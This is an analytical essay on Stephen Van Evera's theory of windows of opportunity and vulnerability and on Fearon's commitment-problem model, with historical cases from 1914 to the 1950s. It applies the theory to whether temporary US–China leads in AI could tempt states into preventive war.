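# Stephen Van Evera's theory of windows of opportunity and vulnerability, and temporary leads in AI

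## How a coming shift in power can lead to war

In *Causes of War* (1999), Stephen Van Evera argues that a state that expects to weaken relative to a rival has a reason to fight, or to risk a fight, while it is still strong. This explanation of war is known in international relations as window theory. Strategists now apply the same reasoning to artificial intelligence, because AI may shift power between states very quickly. If artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, speeds up the building of its own successors, it could soon lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all of them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that this could give one state a decisive advantage over its rivals. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive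 Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether the development of AGI could tempt states into war.

### Windows and first-move advantages

Van Evera hypothesizes that "war is more likely when the relative power of states fluctuates sharply". A window is a period when a state's relative power is falling or about to fall. Historians had long classified some wars as preventive, but scholars began to discuss windows as a cause of war only in the 1980s. In Van Evera's view, those scholars had not explained how windows cause war or how much war windows have caused.

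A window gives the declining state a reason to fight now, while the rising state wants to put war off until the shift in power is complete. If the declining state attacks for this reason, it wages preventive war, which is war begun now to avoid fighting or bargaining later from a weaker position. A first-move advantage, by contrast, gives both sides a reason to act early, because each would gain by mobilising or striking first and has to fear that the other will. A state that attacks because it thinks an enemy attack is imminent wages pre-emptive war. A first-move advantage does not depend on a shift in relative power, so either can occur without the other.

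A war can have both pre-emptive and preventive motives. Van Evera's *Military Power and the Causes of War*, a 2018 summary for his students, lists Israel's 1967 attack on Egypt as an example of pre-emption. His book also describes a preventive motive for the attack. The Arab armies assembling on Israel's borders would eventually have doubled Arab strength, and Israeli officers estimated that each day of waiting would add two hundred casualties if war came.

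Windows differ in what the declining state stands to lose. A window of opportunity is a fading chance to attack or coerce successfully, and a window of vulnerability is a growing exposure to attack or coercion by others. A state that expects to fall from dominance to helplessness faces both. Windows also differ in length. Unequal economic growth can open one that lasts for years, whereas an army that mobilises faster than its enemy has only weeks to use its lead. The cause may be internal (a change in some state's economy or forces) or diplomatic, as when a state briefly has more allies than usual. Israel's earlier war against Egypt, in 1956, had causes of both kinds. A large Czech arms deal the year before was about to make Egypt much stronger, and Britain and France were temporarily willing to fight on Israel's side.

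### Seven effects

A window gives the declining state a reason to fight, but it gives the rising state an equally good reason to keep the peace by making whatever concessions it takes to get through the dangerous years. Much of Van Evera's argument is about why this so often fails. He lists seven effects of windows. Two push the declining state towards war, four hinder the diplomacy that might stop it, and one appears only after power has shifted.

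Van Evera begins with preventive attack. The declining state starts a war before the shift is complete because it expects that it will otherwise have to fight later on worse terms or negotiate from weakness. Frederick the Great attacked Austria in 1756 to interrupt Austrian preparations for a war of revenge. Van Evera finds preventive motives in most of the wars he surveyed, starting with Sparta's fear of a growing Athens. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because leaders who want a war for other reasons also find it useful to say that time is against them.

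Bellicose diplomacy is the milder form of the same impulse. A government that expects inaction to end badly sees even an unwanted war as less calamitous, so it makes harsher demands and accepts more risk in a crisis. Van Evera describes a "touchstone" argument for doing so, which Germans used in July 1914. It holds that a state should provoke its rival to see whether it fights. If the rival does, the reasoning goes, it would have fought later anyway, and the war has come at a better moment. The argument's weak point is its assumption that a rival who fights when provoked now would also have fought later without provocation.

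Windows damage bargaining by destroying faith in agreements. The declining state wonders whether the rising state will keep its word once nobody can force it to, and the rising state knows that its rival won't believe even a sincere offer. In the 1930s, Palestinian Arab leaders doubted the worth of any settlement with the Zionists, partly because they feared that the Zionists would break it once Jewish numbers and power in Palestine had grown. An agreement that froze the two sides' relative power would avoid this problem, but diplomats seldom control the forces that open a window, such as population or economic growth.

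Both governments also come to expect war, which itself makes war more likely. A rising state that fears preventive attack may act pre-emptively if it sees an advantage in moving first, as Russia did when it mobilised against Germany in 1914. Where power shifts back and forth, a state may attack to close a window of opportunity that its rival would have later. Hitler defended his plan to attack France partly by arguing that France would strike from behind if Germany first turned east against the Soviet Union.

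A rising state has good reason to hide its grievances, because voicing them might provoke the attack it fears. But other states cannot settle disputes or correct misunderstandings they don't know about. If the rising state does intend aggression, hiding its aims also means that its future victims arm too late to deter it. Hitler professed peace in 1933 while Germany was still weak, and his propaganda minister, Goebbels, later remarked that France ought to have attacked then. The concealment misled the Germans too. Van Evera suggests they might have curbed their aims if they had known from the start that those aims would bring war with the United States.

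His sixth effect is haste. In 1755 Britain and France were close to settling a dispute over the Ohio Valley that had grown largely out of false intelligence. France, fearing war, hurried troops to North America before the British navy could close the Atlantic, and carried them in warships stripped of guns. Britain took the chance to attack a disarmed fleet, and the talks ended. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, by contrast, the American government had time to change its mind. For the first three days most of its policymakers favoured an air strike. They developed the idea of a naval quarantine on the fourth day, and a week later they saw the value of a pledge not to invade Cuba, which helped to end the crisis.

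Even if a window closes without a war, the shift in power leaves the two states in dispute. States expect territory, spheres of influence and status in proportion to their power. The risen state asks for more, and the declined state refuses, partly because one concession may invite the next demand and partly because its government cannot agree on what to give up. Van Evera takes this argument from the political scientist Robert Gilpin, who held that no risen state has ever accepted the old status quo. It is the only argument on the list in which the stronger state presses for change. A declining state that waits therefore has reason to fear even a rival with no plans to attack it.

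### What makes a window dangerous

Anything that changes relative power can open a window. Arms races do so unless both sides build at exactly the same pace, and secrecy can widen the gap because a state that learns late of a rival's build-up also responds late. Uneven economic growth and shifting alliances can open windows too. So can a war elsewhere, if it pulls an army away from a border and exposes that border to attack by a neighbour that would not otherwise have dared.

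Many such shifts do not lead to war. A declining state may find new allies or build up its own strength, which gives it less to fear from waiting. States with few conflicts of interest have little reason to expect a later war, and so little reason to start one early. A window can even make peace more likely, if the rising state postpones a confrontation until the dispute has faded, or if the declining state decides to settle while it still has something to bargain with. Van Evera thinks these conditions are rare, but he bases this on a reading of many cases, without a count of the windows that opened and closed in peace.

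How much a given shift matters depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how easy it is to conquer compared with how easy it is to defend. Van Evera (1998) proposes one measure of this balance in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*: the advantage in resources that an attacker needs for a given chance of conquering its target. Suppose that a rising state has half its rival's forces today and will have twice its rival's forces in a few years. If an attacker can win with less than a 2:1 advantage, the declining state could conquer its rival now but will be open to conquest later, so it faces a large window of opportunity and of vulnerability. If an attacker needs a 3:1 advantage, neither state can conquer the other before or after the shift, so the shift opens no window.

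The ease of conquest depends on military technology and doctrine, but also on geography, social structure and alliances. Beliefs matter too, because leaders who think conquest is easy will act as if it were. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon (1995) points out that some offensive weapons make both total victory and total defeat more likely, which should make war less attractive to states that care most about survival. Van Evera accepts this logic but finds very few policymakers in history who reasoned that way. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to let any state take large amounts of territory from a nuclear-armed one. If he is right, even a long lead in AI would open only a small window of this kind.

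Van Evera argues that most of the windows leaders see are not real. In his judgement, France in 1792 and 1870, the United States in 1812, the Confederacy in 1861, Germany in 1914 and Israel in 1956 all went to war over windows that were unreal or too small to exploit. Preventive war, which Bismarck called "suicide for fear of death", did benefit Japan in 1904, Israel in 1967 and the United States against Iraq in 1991, but more often it brought on the ruin it was meant to avert.

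This list combines two different mistakes. Some governments feared a decline that was not coming, while others correctly foresaw their decline but misjudged what a war could do for them. Van Evera sees Japan in 1941 roughly as a case of the second mistake. Better intelligence about a rival's strength should help a government that imagines its own decline, but it may do little for one that sees the trend correctly and has convinced itself that it can win. Van Evera leaves open the question of why leaders so often see windows that do not exist.

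### Fearon's commitment problem

Fearon argues in his article that a window could cause war even between governments that make no mistakes. Because war is costly, there should always be some division of the thing in dispute that both sides would prefer to fighting, and rational leaders ought to find it. They may fail because each side has private information about its strength or resolve and an incentive to misrepresent it. They may also fail because of the commitment problem, which arises when a rising state cannot bind itself to keep today's bargain once it is stronger. Fearon credited an earlier version of Van Evera's work as the only study of preventive war to examine this problem at any length, and Van Evera's book cites Fearon's article.

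In the model, two states divide a prize worth 1 in every period, forever. Each period, the rising state demands a share x, and the declining state either accepts the rest or goes to war. The winner of a war keeps the whole prize from then on. The rising state would win a war now with probability p₁, and a war in any later period with a higher probability p₂. War subtracts c from the declining state's payoff. Both states value a payoff in the next period at δ times the same payoff now, where the discount factor δ is between 0 and 1.

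The way to solve the model is to start with the later periods. Once it is strong, the rising state will demand as much as it can get without provoking a war, which works out as x₂ = p₂ + c(1 − δ). In the first period the most it can do to keep the peace is to demand nothing. The declining state therefore compares two sums:

- war now: (1 − p₁)/(1 − δ) − c
- the best possible peace: 1 + δ(1 − x₂)/(1 − δ)

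Putting in the value of x₂ and simplifying, the declining state attacks if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Roughly, it attacks if the coming fall in its power is large compared with what a war would cost it.

With δ = 0.9, the whole stream of prizes is worth 10. If c = 2 and p₁ = 0.4, war now gives the declining state a 0.6 chance of winning 10, minus a cost of 2, so it is worth 4. If the rival's chance of winning is about to rise to 0.7, the rival will demand 0.9 of the prize in every later period and leave 0.1. Even if the rival gives up the whole prize today, peace is worth only 1 now plus 0.9 for all later periods, or 1.9 in total, so the declining state attacks. If the rival's chance will rise only to 0.42, the rival will demand 0.62 of each later prize. Peace can then be worth as much as 4.42 to the declining state, so a bargain exists. The declining state attacks if p₂, the rival's later chance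 of winning, is above about 0.47.

There is a deal in the first case that both states would prefer to war. A permanent split that left the declining state 0.45 of the prize would be worth 4.5 to it, more than the 4 it expects from fighting. The same split would be worth 5.5 to the rising state, which could expect at most 4 from a war now. What stops them is that one period later the rising state could demand 0.9 and get it, and both of them know this in advance. Raising the cost of war does not easily save the peace either. With the odds moving from 0.4 to 0.7, the declining state goes on preferring war until the cost to it reaches 5, half the value of everything at stake. (Above a cost of 3 the rising state can demand the entire prize later on, and the simple formula no longer applies.)

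Fearon shows that the mistrust Van Evera described between rising and declining states requires no error or malice. The two states in his model agree about their relative power, understand each other's motives and would both like to avoid the costs of war. He also changes what the declining state fears. Even if it expects no attack, it fears the peace that it will have to accept later. Fearon's example is the American-led war over Kuwait in 1991. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but control of the Gulf's oil would have given it a great deal of bargaining power. In the model, if the rising state can hand over some of the sources of its new strength, it may remove the reason to attack it. Fearon sees an example in the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory allowed its rivals matching gains.

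*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies the argument to superintelligence. It supposes that the first state to develop superintelligence may gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all other states. No earlier promise could bind that state, so its rivals may prefer to fight before it gains the advantage. The essay calls this "pre-emptive" war, but it would be preventive war, because the rivals are not reacting to an imminent attack.

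Fearon gets this clarity by leaving out much of what interests Van Evera. In his model, both states know the true odds now and later, so neither misperceives them, and bargaining takes no time, so neither is rushed. Fearon left out misperception and haste to see whether war was still possible without them, not because he thought them unimportant. More openness and slower diplomacy can help prevent war where leaders are mistaken or rushed. But if one state's odds of winning are moving from 0.4 to 0.7, two perfectly informed states will still fight unless something can make that state keep its word. Fearon was cautious about how often this happens. He doubted that preventive logic had produced the war of 1914 by itself, and thought it more likely that, in 1914 and in other cases, it had made governments more willing to take risks whose outcome they misjudged.

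## What the historical cases show

Fearon's model shows how a coming shift in power could lead to war. Whether such shifts have actually led to war depends on what particular governments feared and why they acted.

### How Van Evera tests the theory

Van Evera tests window theory by checking its account of how windows work. The most direct test would compare many states and eras to see whether wars are more common where windows are larger, but he leaves it out because measuring windows throughout history would take so much work. If the theory's account is right, preventive attacks, harsh diplomacy, hurried decisions and distrust of agreements should be more common in states that face large windows than in other states, and should become more common in a single state as its window opens. Leaders should cite the coming shift in power to explain their choices, and officials who see a large window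 should favour tougher policies than colleagues who see a small one.

Van Evera tests these predictions against Japan in 1940–41, Germany in 1933–45 and the United States in 1950–54. He covers July 1914 in a chapter that mainly tests his ideas about the offence-defence balance. In all four cases he looks at the windows leaders believed in as well as the real ones, since a shift in power can influence a government only if its leaders notice it. Minutes, letters and memoirs are good records of such beliefs, but they also contain excuses. The method can show that fear of decline influenced a decision, but not how often such fear leads to war.

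### Germany in July 1914

After Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the Austrian heir, was assassinated in June 1914, Germany encouraged Austria-Hungary to crush Serbia. This risked war with Russia, which protected Serbia, and with Russia's ally France. Van Evera (1984), in an article on the "cult of the offensive", argues that German leaders took the risk partly because they expected Russia to grow stronger relative to Germany. Russia had begun a programme to enlarge its peacetime army by 40 per cent and its officer corps by 29 per cent by 1917, and it was building military railways in Poland.

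Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, had been calling for war since at least December 1912, when he said it was unavoidable and "the sooner the better". Gottlieb von Jagow, who ran the foreign ministry, later recalled Moltke telling him in May 1914 that Germany was still a match for its enemies but would not be in two or three years, and asking him to pursue a policy that would provoke a war soon. During the July crisis, Moltke said that Germany would "never hit it again so well", because the French and Russian armies had not finished expanding.

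The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann-Hollweg, was gloomier and less eager. He wondered whether to plant trees on his estate near Berlin, because he expected the Russians to be there in a few years. Van Evera thinks Bethmann-Hollweg saw a window too small to justify starting a war against Russia, France and Britain, but large enough to justify risking one to subdue Serbia. In 1918 Bethmann-Hollweg conceded that the war had been preventive "in a certain sense".

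The assassination also opened a shorter, diplomatic window. Austria-Hungary could hardly stay out of a war that began over Serbia, though it might have stayed out of one that began over a colony. German leaders hoped that Britain would remain neutral if Russia appeared to be the aggressor. In Van Evera's interpretation, they probably preferred a war against France and Russia to the status quo, but preferred the status quo to a war that included Britain. This would explain why they escalated the crisis, then tried to calm it after 29 July, once British neutrality looked doubtful.

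The window looked large because German leaders believed that conquest was easy. The general staff expected to defeat France within four weeks, and the Kaiser told departing troops that they would be home before the leaves fell. But machine guns, accurate rifles, barbed wire, trenches and railways had given defenders a great advantage. Had German leaders understood this, they would have been less afraid of a larger Russian army in 1917 and less hopeful of a quick victory in 1914.

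The same kind of reasoning shaped Germany's war plan, the Schlieffen plan. German planners feared that France would attack to recover its lost provinces once German troops were busy in the east. They also knew that Germany could mobilise faster than its enemies combined, so its relative strength would peak in the first weeks of a war. For both reasons, they planned to attack France at once, through Belgium, even if the quarrel was with Russia.

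Van Evera notes that Britain was losing ground to Germany in economic and military strength over the long run, yet its officials expressed little fear of decline and did not seriously discuss preventive war. He had predicted this, since Britain was an island and harder to conquer. In this case, though, a real and lasting decline had little effect on a state that felt safe.

Some of the German evidence counts against fear as a motive. In 1910 the foreign secretary, Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, privately admitted that nobody would start a war if Germany didn't. Van Evera, who quotes the remark, accepts that members of the elite exaggerated foreign threats to strengthen their position at home, and that the army did so for its own ends. He replies that the German public believed these exaggerations and then pushed the government towards recklessness. On this account insecurity still helped cause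 the war, but through public opinion rather than through a chancellor's decision to act on his forecast of the balance of power in 1917.

The political scientist Dale Copeland goes further than Van Evera, arguing that major wars typically begin when a militarily dominant state expects a deep decline, and that Germany in 1914 was such a state and wanted a major war. Vasquez, in *Was the first world war a preventive war?*, calls Copeland the clearest exponent of the view that Germany brought the war about for preventive reasons. Copeland and Van Evera disagree mainly about Germany's peace efforts in the last days of July, which Van Evera sees as a real change of mind and Copeland sees as a way of putting the blame on Russia.

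Some evidence supports Copeland's reading. Levy, in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), reports that Bethmann-Hollweg insisted on letting Russia mobilise first because he worried about British opinion and about whether Germany's Social Democrats would vote to fund anything but a defensive war. But a government that hopes to avoid a war also has reason to let the other side move first. Levy points out that behaviour alone cannot settle such cases, so historians have to look for evidence of what leaders wanted.

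Levy, in *Preventive War*, treats fear of decline as one cause of war among several, and says he knows of no war for which it was sufficient. The strength of this motive depends on how large, fast and permanent leaders expect the shift in power to be, and on whether they think the rival will use its new power against them. It also depends on their chance of winning now with acceptable losses, and on whether allies or rearmament could protect them instead. In 1914 German commanders expected that for years to come they could beat Russia if it fought alone, but they feared that by 1917 they would lose a war against Russia and France together. The Franco-Russian alliance therefore mattered as much as Russia's growth.

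Whether 1914 was a preventive war therefore depends partly on definition. Vasquez observes that some scholars apply the label if anyone in the state that starts the war has a preventive motive. By that definition, Moltke's motive alone would make it a preventive war. There is good evidence that fear of Russia's rise made German leaders more willing to risk war, but much weaker evidence that they would have fought for this reason without the alliance system, the hope of British neutrality and their illusions about the advantages of attacking.

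### Japan and Germany in the Second World War

In 1941 Japan's leaders expected their naval strength to decline relative to that of the United States. Japan had secretly begun a large naval build-up in 1937, and the United States did not respond in earnest until France fell in 1940. According to Van Evera, Japanese planners put the ratio of their navy to the American one at 7:10 in late 1941, and expected it to fall to 5:10 in 1943 and 3:10 in 1944. They thought a ratio of 5:10 would give them a chance of victory, because Japan would be defending and a large part of the American fleet was in the Atlantic. The war in Europe had also left the French, Dutch and British colonies in Asia almost unprotected, and Germany's attack on the Soviet Union had made a Soviet attack on Japan less likely.

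Japan could have waited a year or more on the naval figures alone. The American oil embargo of July 1941 ruled that out, since Japan's oil stocks would last two years at most and its navy could not sail without them. Planners also wanted to move south in winter, when the Soviet Union could not easily attack in the north. Japan had a window of opportunity in Asia and a window of vulnerability at home, and both gave it reason to attack in the same few months.

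Japan's government decided in a rush. In early September the Liaison Conference, where military and civilian leaders set policy, gave itself until 10 October to decide on war. It missed the deadline, but the pressure continued. On 23 October the navy's chief of staff, Osami Nagano, complained that the fleet was burning 400 tons of oil an hour, and his army counterpart refused to spend four or five days on further study. A week later two ministers asked for one more day to think. Hideki Tojo, by then prime minister, insisted on a decision within two days, "even if we have to meet all night". The conferences apparently never seriously examined whether Japan could win.

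Haste and distrust damaged the negotiations too. In mid-October Fumimaro Konoye, Tojo's predecessor, thought a compromise with the United States was possible, but Tojo objected that it would take too long to arrange. Tojo had also argued in September that the Americans would use any agreement to gain strength and then attack. Nagano put the chance of a later American attack at about even, and the army's vice-chief of staff thought war was certain. The finance and foreign ministers doubted that the United States would attack and opposed war for that reason. As the theory predicts, the officials who most feared a later attack were the most willing to go to war.

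Other causes contributed, including extreme nationalism and a low opinion of America's will to fight, but Van Evera argues that these alone cannot explain why Japan attacked a country with ten times its industrial power. He adds that if Japan had waited until the spring of 1942, it might never have gone to war, because by then the German victory its plans depended on looked doubtful. Levy considers Japan an important exception to the rule that weaker states seldom start preventive wars against stronger ones. Japan also partly created the window itself, since the embargo was a response to its advance into Indochina. Its government expected the United States to remain hostile, and so treated the oil shortage as a reason to go to war rather than to stop expanding.

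Van Evera compares windows and Hitler's ideology as explanations of Germany's conduct in 1933–45. Ideology explains the murder of the Jews, and both predict the attack on the Soviet Union. But he argues that only windows predict the wars against France, Britain and the United States, because Hitler's declared aim was land in the east. Even if he is right, windows explain the order and timing of Hitler's wars better than why he wanted conquest.

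### The United States, 1945–54

The United States was the only country with atomic weapons from 1945 until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first. American planners did not think these weapons were decisive, even though in hindsight those years look like an ideal time for a preventive war. The historian David Holloway recounts that a committee of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, concluded in May 1949 that even atomic strikes on seventy cities would not defeat the Soviet Union.

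Van Evera's test starts in 1950, after the American nuclear monopoly had ended. Between February and April of that year, as *America's Cold Warrior* describes, Paul Nitze led the team that wrote NSC-68, a secret study for the National Security Council that warned of a grave Soviet threat. The study and the outbreak of the Korean War in June set off the largest peacetime military build-up in American history. Defence spending rose from $13.1 billion in 1950, or 4.6 per cent of national output, to $46.6 billion, or 12.8 per cent, in 1954, with most of the rise coming by 1952.

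Van Evera names the military writer George Fielding Eliot and the political theorist James Burnham, who published books in 1949 and 1950, among the open advocates of preventive war. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly called for a war to compel peace, and the Truman administration disowned his speech. NSC-68 itself rejected the idea. President Eisenhower considered it briefly in September 1953, when he asked his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, whether "our duty to future generations did not require us to initiate war" at the best available moment. He did not pursue it, and said on another occasion that the only thing worse than losing a global war was winning one.

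Van Evera relies on the historian Marc Trachtenberg's finding that American officials advised caution while they thought the United States was weak but growing stronger, and became tougher when they thought its strength was peaking. American plans for responding to a Soviet attack on Berlin did not include general war in 1950–51, but did from 1952. In Indochina, the military opposed fighting China in 1950, but two years later it planned to attack the Chinese mainland if China intervened. In February 1951 Secretary of State Dean Acheson opposed a general advance into North Korea because the United States was not yet ready to risk a wider war, but that August the government began to lift its restraints there. Soviet policy changed in the opposite direction. Moscow backed North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950, but in 1952 it offered to accept a reunified, neutral Germany.

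A change of president does not explain this pattern, because American policy began to harden under Truman. It is harder to rule out that governments may simply become bolder when they are strong, whether or not they expect to weaken later. The best evidence against this comes from officials' statements about time. In 1953 a study group working for Eisenhower warned that time had been working against the United States, and recommended an aggressive policy while admitting that it carried a substantial risk of general war. In June 1954 the Joint Chiefs wanted to press American demands while the country still had atomic superiority.

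Even so, the United States did not attack, and Van Evera counts this as a failed prediction. He gives several reasons. American leaders expected a war to be very costly and their allies to disapprove. They also saw little vulnerability in letting the window of opportunity close, because they expected their superiority to give way to parity and had little fear that the Soviet Union would later threaten the country's independence. After Stalin died in 1953, milder Soviet behaviour persuaded some of them that war was not inevitable.

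Levy also raises the possibility that democracies are more reluctant to fight preventive wars. He cites the strategist Bernard Brodie, who wrote in 1959 that Americans supported bold military action only when they were very angry or frightened, and that a sudden rise in an enemy's strength was not frightening enough. Levy finds a difference of degree plausible but rejects the claim that democracies never fight such wars. Fear of an Iraqi nuclear weapon, for example, was a main public justification for the American war against Iraq in 2003.

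### Objections and replies

In a 1984 article, Richard Ned Lebow questioned whether states act on windows of opportunity. Levy replied that Lebow had looked mainly at states with a favourable military balance, and less at states that expected to lose one. This reply is fair but does not cover every case. Britain and France together outspent Germany on defence by about two to one in 1933, and by 1937–38 Germany was outspending them by the same margin. They never considered preventive war while they were ahead. Van Evera answers that they underestimated Hitler's aggressiveness and that British intelligence missed the scale of German rearmament. Levy adds that Britain expected the shift to be temporary.

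These explanations may be correct, but a theory with enough conditions can account for any peaceful window after the event. The conditions would be more convincing if scholars used them to predict which windows will lead to war. Lebow's own earlier research supports a weaker version of the theory. He found that fear of decline was a major motive for the governments that started several dangerous crises. The American case of 1950–54 also fits this version, since the US government took more risks but did not choose war.

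A. F. K. Organski and Jacek Kugler raised a more basic objection in *The War Ledger* (1980). They suggested that during a shift in power the rising state is more likely than the declining one to start a war. Levy accepts that a rapid rise may tempt a challenger, but he thinks a shrinking lead has a greater effect on the stronger state. Levy's argument is stronger, because a rising state can usually get better terms by waiting. But rising states do not always wait. Levy asks why Russia confronted Germany in 1914 instead of waiting until its army was ready, and he leaves the question open.

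Van Evera's theory can account for aggressive rising states, because he argues that a state whose power has already grown will demand more territory and status. But this makes the theory harder to test. If a declining state's attack before the shift and a risen state's attack after it both count in the theory's favour, a test has to check the timing and motives of the attack as well as who attacked.

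Van Evera's choice of cases can also be criticized. He picked cases with good records, very large or very small windows, and big changes over time. Political scientists are usually advised not to study only wars, choose cases in which the supposed cause is unusually strong, or test a theory on the cases that inspired it. He says he has "never found" these rules useful and that his case studies break them all. He argues that a theory's predictions are firmest where its cause is strongest, so a failure there would be especially damaging. A critic can answer that a very strong cause is bound to have some visible effect, so success there proves less.

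Van Evera's best answer is the comparisons within each case, which show the same government behaving differently as its window opens. But the wider survey behind his book concentrates on thirty wars. Later applications of the theory do not necessarily add to the evidence. *Putin's Preventive War* (2025) presents Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine as an attempt to act before Ukraine could join NATO, but it assumes the theory is valid and uses it to interpret the facts.

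The large statistical comparison that Van Evera left out would have its own problems. Levy points out that the usual measures of national power, such as the size of armies, economies and populations, capture gradual change well but miss sudden jumps. His examples include the railway that let Russia move troops to East Asia in 1904, the Czech arms sale to Egypt in 1955 and Iraq's nuclear programme. Each gave a rival a reason to attack early.

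## When the AI leader fears losing its lead

To apply window theory to AI, one must first identify the declining state. Van Evera did not write about AI, so this must be inferred from his definitions. If a lead is temporary, the leader is the declining state. It is as far ahead as it will ever be, and its window of opportunity closes as the laggard catches up. If a lead grows because better AI helps the leader build still better AI, the laggard is the declining state and has a window of vulnerability. The leader can then wait without losing its lead.

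A leader has a stronger reason to act if it expects the laggard to overtake it rather than just catch up, because it then faces a window of vulnerability as well as a window of opportunity. American leaders in the early 1950s expected the Soviet Union only to reach parity.

The two governments may also hold different forecasts. If the leader expects the laggard to catch up, while the laggard expects the leader to pull away, both think they are declining and have a reason to act now. If each instead expected to gain on the other, both would be content to wait. Neither situation can arise in Fearon's 1995 model, where the two states agree about the odds.

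### How long leads last

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that in early December 2026 the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, which are American. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), the research group Epoch AI found a longer gap in cybersecurity, where downloadable models were at least six months behind in October.

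These figures only roughly measure the gap between the United States and China, because they leave out unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the analyst Peter Wildeford, who points out that companies' internal models are stronger than their public ones, and that companies run them with far more computing power than outsiders can. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too.

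A state's power also depends on what it does with its models. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, note that a state might gain its advantage by spreading AGI through its economy, even if it wasn't the first to develop it. An American company's lead also doesn't automatically belong to the American government, but rivals may assume that it does. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power.

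Leads between companies can disappear quickly. In August 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Google DeepMind was no longer a frontier laboratory, according to DeepTech's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026). By the end of September, Google's new model had matched OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53 points on an index described in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), up from 30 for Google's previous large model. But Google has vast computing resources, so its recovery is weak evidence that a laggard short of chips could catch up.

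### Whether leads grow

Suppose that a laggard follows the leader's path exactly three months later. If AI doubles the speed of research for everyone who reaches a certain level, the delay stays at three months, but the leader's systems pull further ahead in ability because three months of work now produce as much progress as six months did before. If only the leader speeds up, the gap in ability widens much faster. After a year at double speed, a three-month lead has grown to fifteen months of progress at the old pace.

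The best evidence of such a speed-up comes from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models and spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. A figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, the estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

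This is good evidence that AI is speeding up AI research at one leading company. Leads will grow if laggards speed up less, but METR's figures do not show whether they do. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. Such secrecy may protect a lead, but it also keeps rival governments from knowing how fast the lead is growing.

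Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about its own work. Its October 2026 safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon*, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research. AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved. A month later, according to DeepTech, the laboratory's new head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited Gemini's recovery to recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors. The two statements may be compatible, since AI can contribute a lot to particular improvements without yet speeding up the whole process.

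Given this evidence, it would be reasonable for the American government to expect China to catch up within months and for the Chinese government to expect to fall further behind. These forecasts would give both governments a window.

### The case for using a lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument that a short lead matters in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). If AI takes over AI research, he wrote, "a lead of mere months could be decisive", because months could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) classifies this argument as part of a "dominance doctrine", which holds that the first state to build superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage.

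Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) that a coalition of democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), he wrote that a "temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". By September 2026 his emphasis had changed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Amodei called on the industry to slow down because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. The two views are compatible if Chinese companies slow down too, but American companies would give up part of their lead if they slowed down alone.

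During its atomic monopoly, the United States could have coerced the Soviet Union, tried to extend its lead, bargained from strength or waited. An AI leader has the same options, but they work differently.

Coercion would mean using the lead to stop other states' AI programmes, by threat or by force. Amadori and colleagues point out that this could make the leading state's dominance permanent. It would be worth trying only if the lead gave that state enough military power, and American planners doubted that even the atomic bomb gave them enough.

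Extending the lead is more tempting than it was in the 1940s because AI, unlike atomic bombs, can help design its successors. But if the leader succeeds, the laggard becomes the declining side. The leader's window closes and one opens for the laggard, which now has to fear falling behind for good.

Aschenbrenner argued that once it was clear that the United States would win, it should offer to leave China and other adversaries alone and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with them if they accepted limits on its spread. He expected them to agree because they would know that they could not win, and he hoped that the offer would forestall a last attempt at sabotage. But the laggard may do better by trying to catch up until American victory is certain, and by then it has to trust a promise that nobody will be able to enforce.

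A leader that expects parity and finds it acceptable loses little by waiting. Waiting also gives it more time to work on safety. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, and that this is also when developers would be most likely to lose control of it. A leader that hurries to use a closing window would therefore have the least time to prepare when the technical risk is greatest.

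### Turning an AI lead into military power

Better models alone do not let a state impose its will on others. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would give a state a decisive military advantage only if it raised military capability too suddenly for rivals to keep up and also undermined nuclear deterrence.

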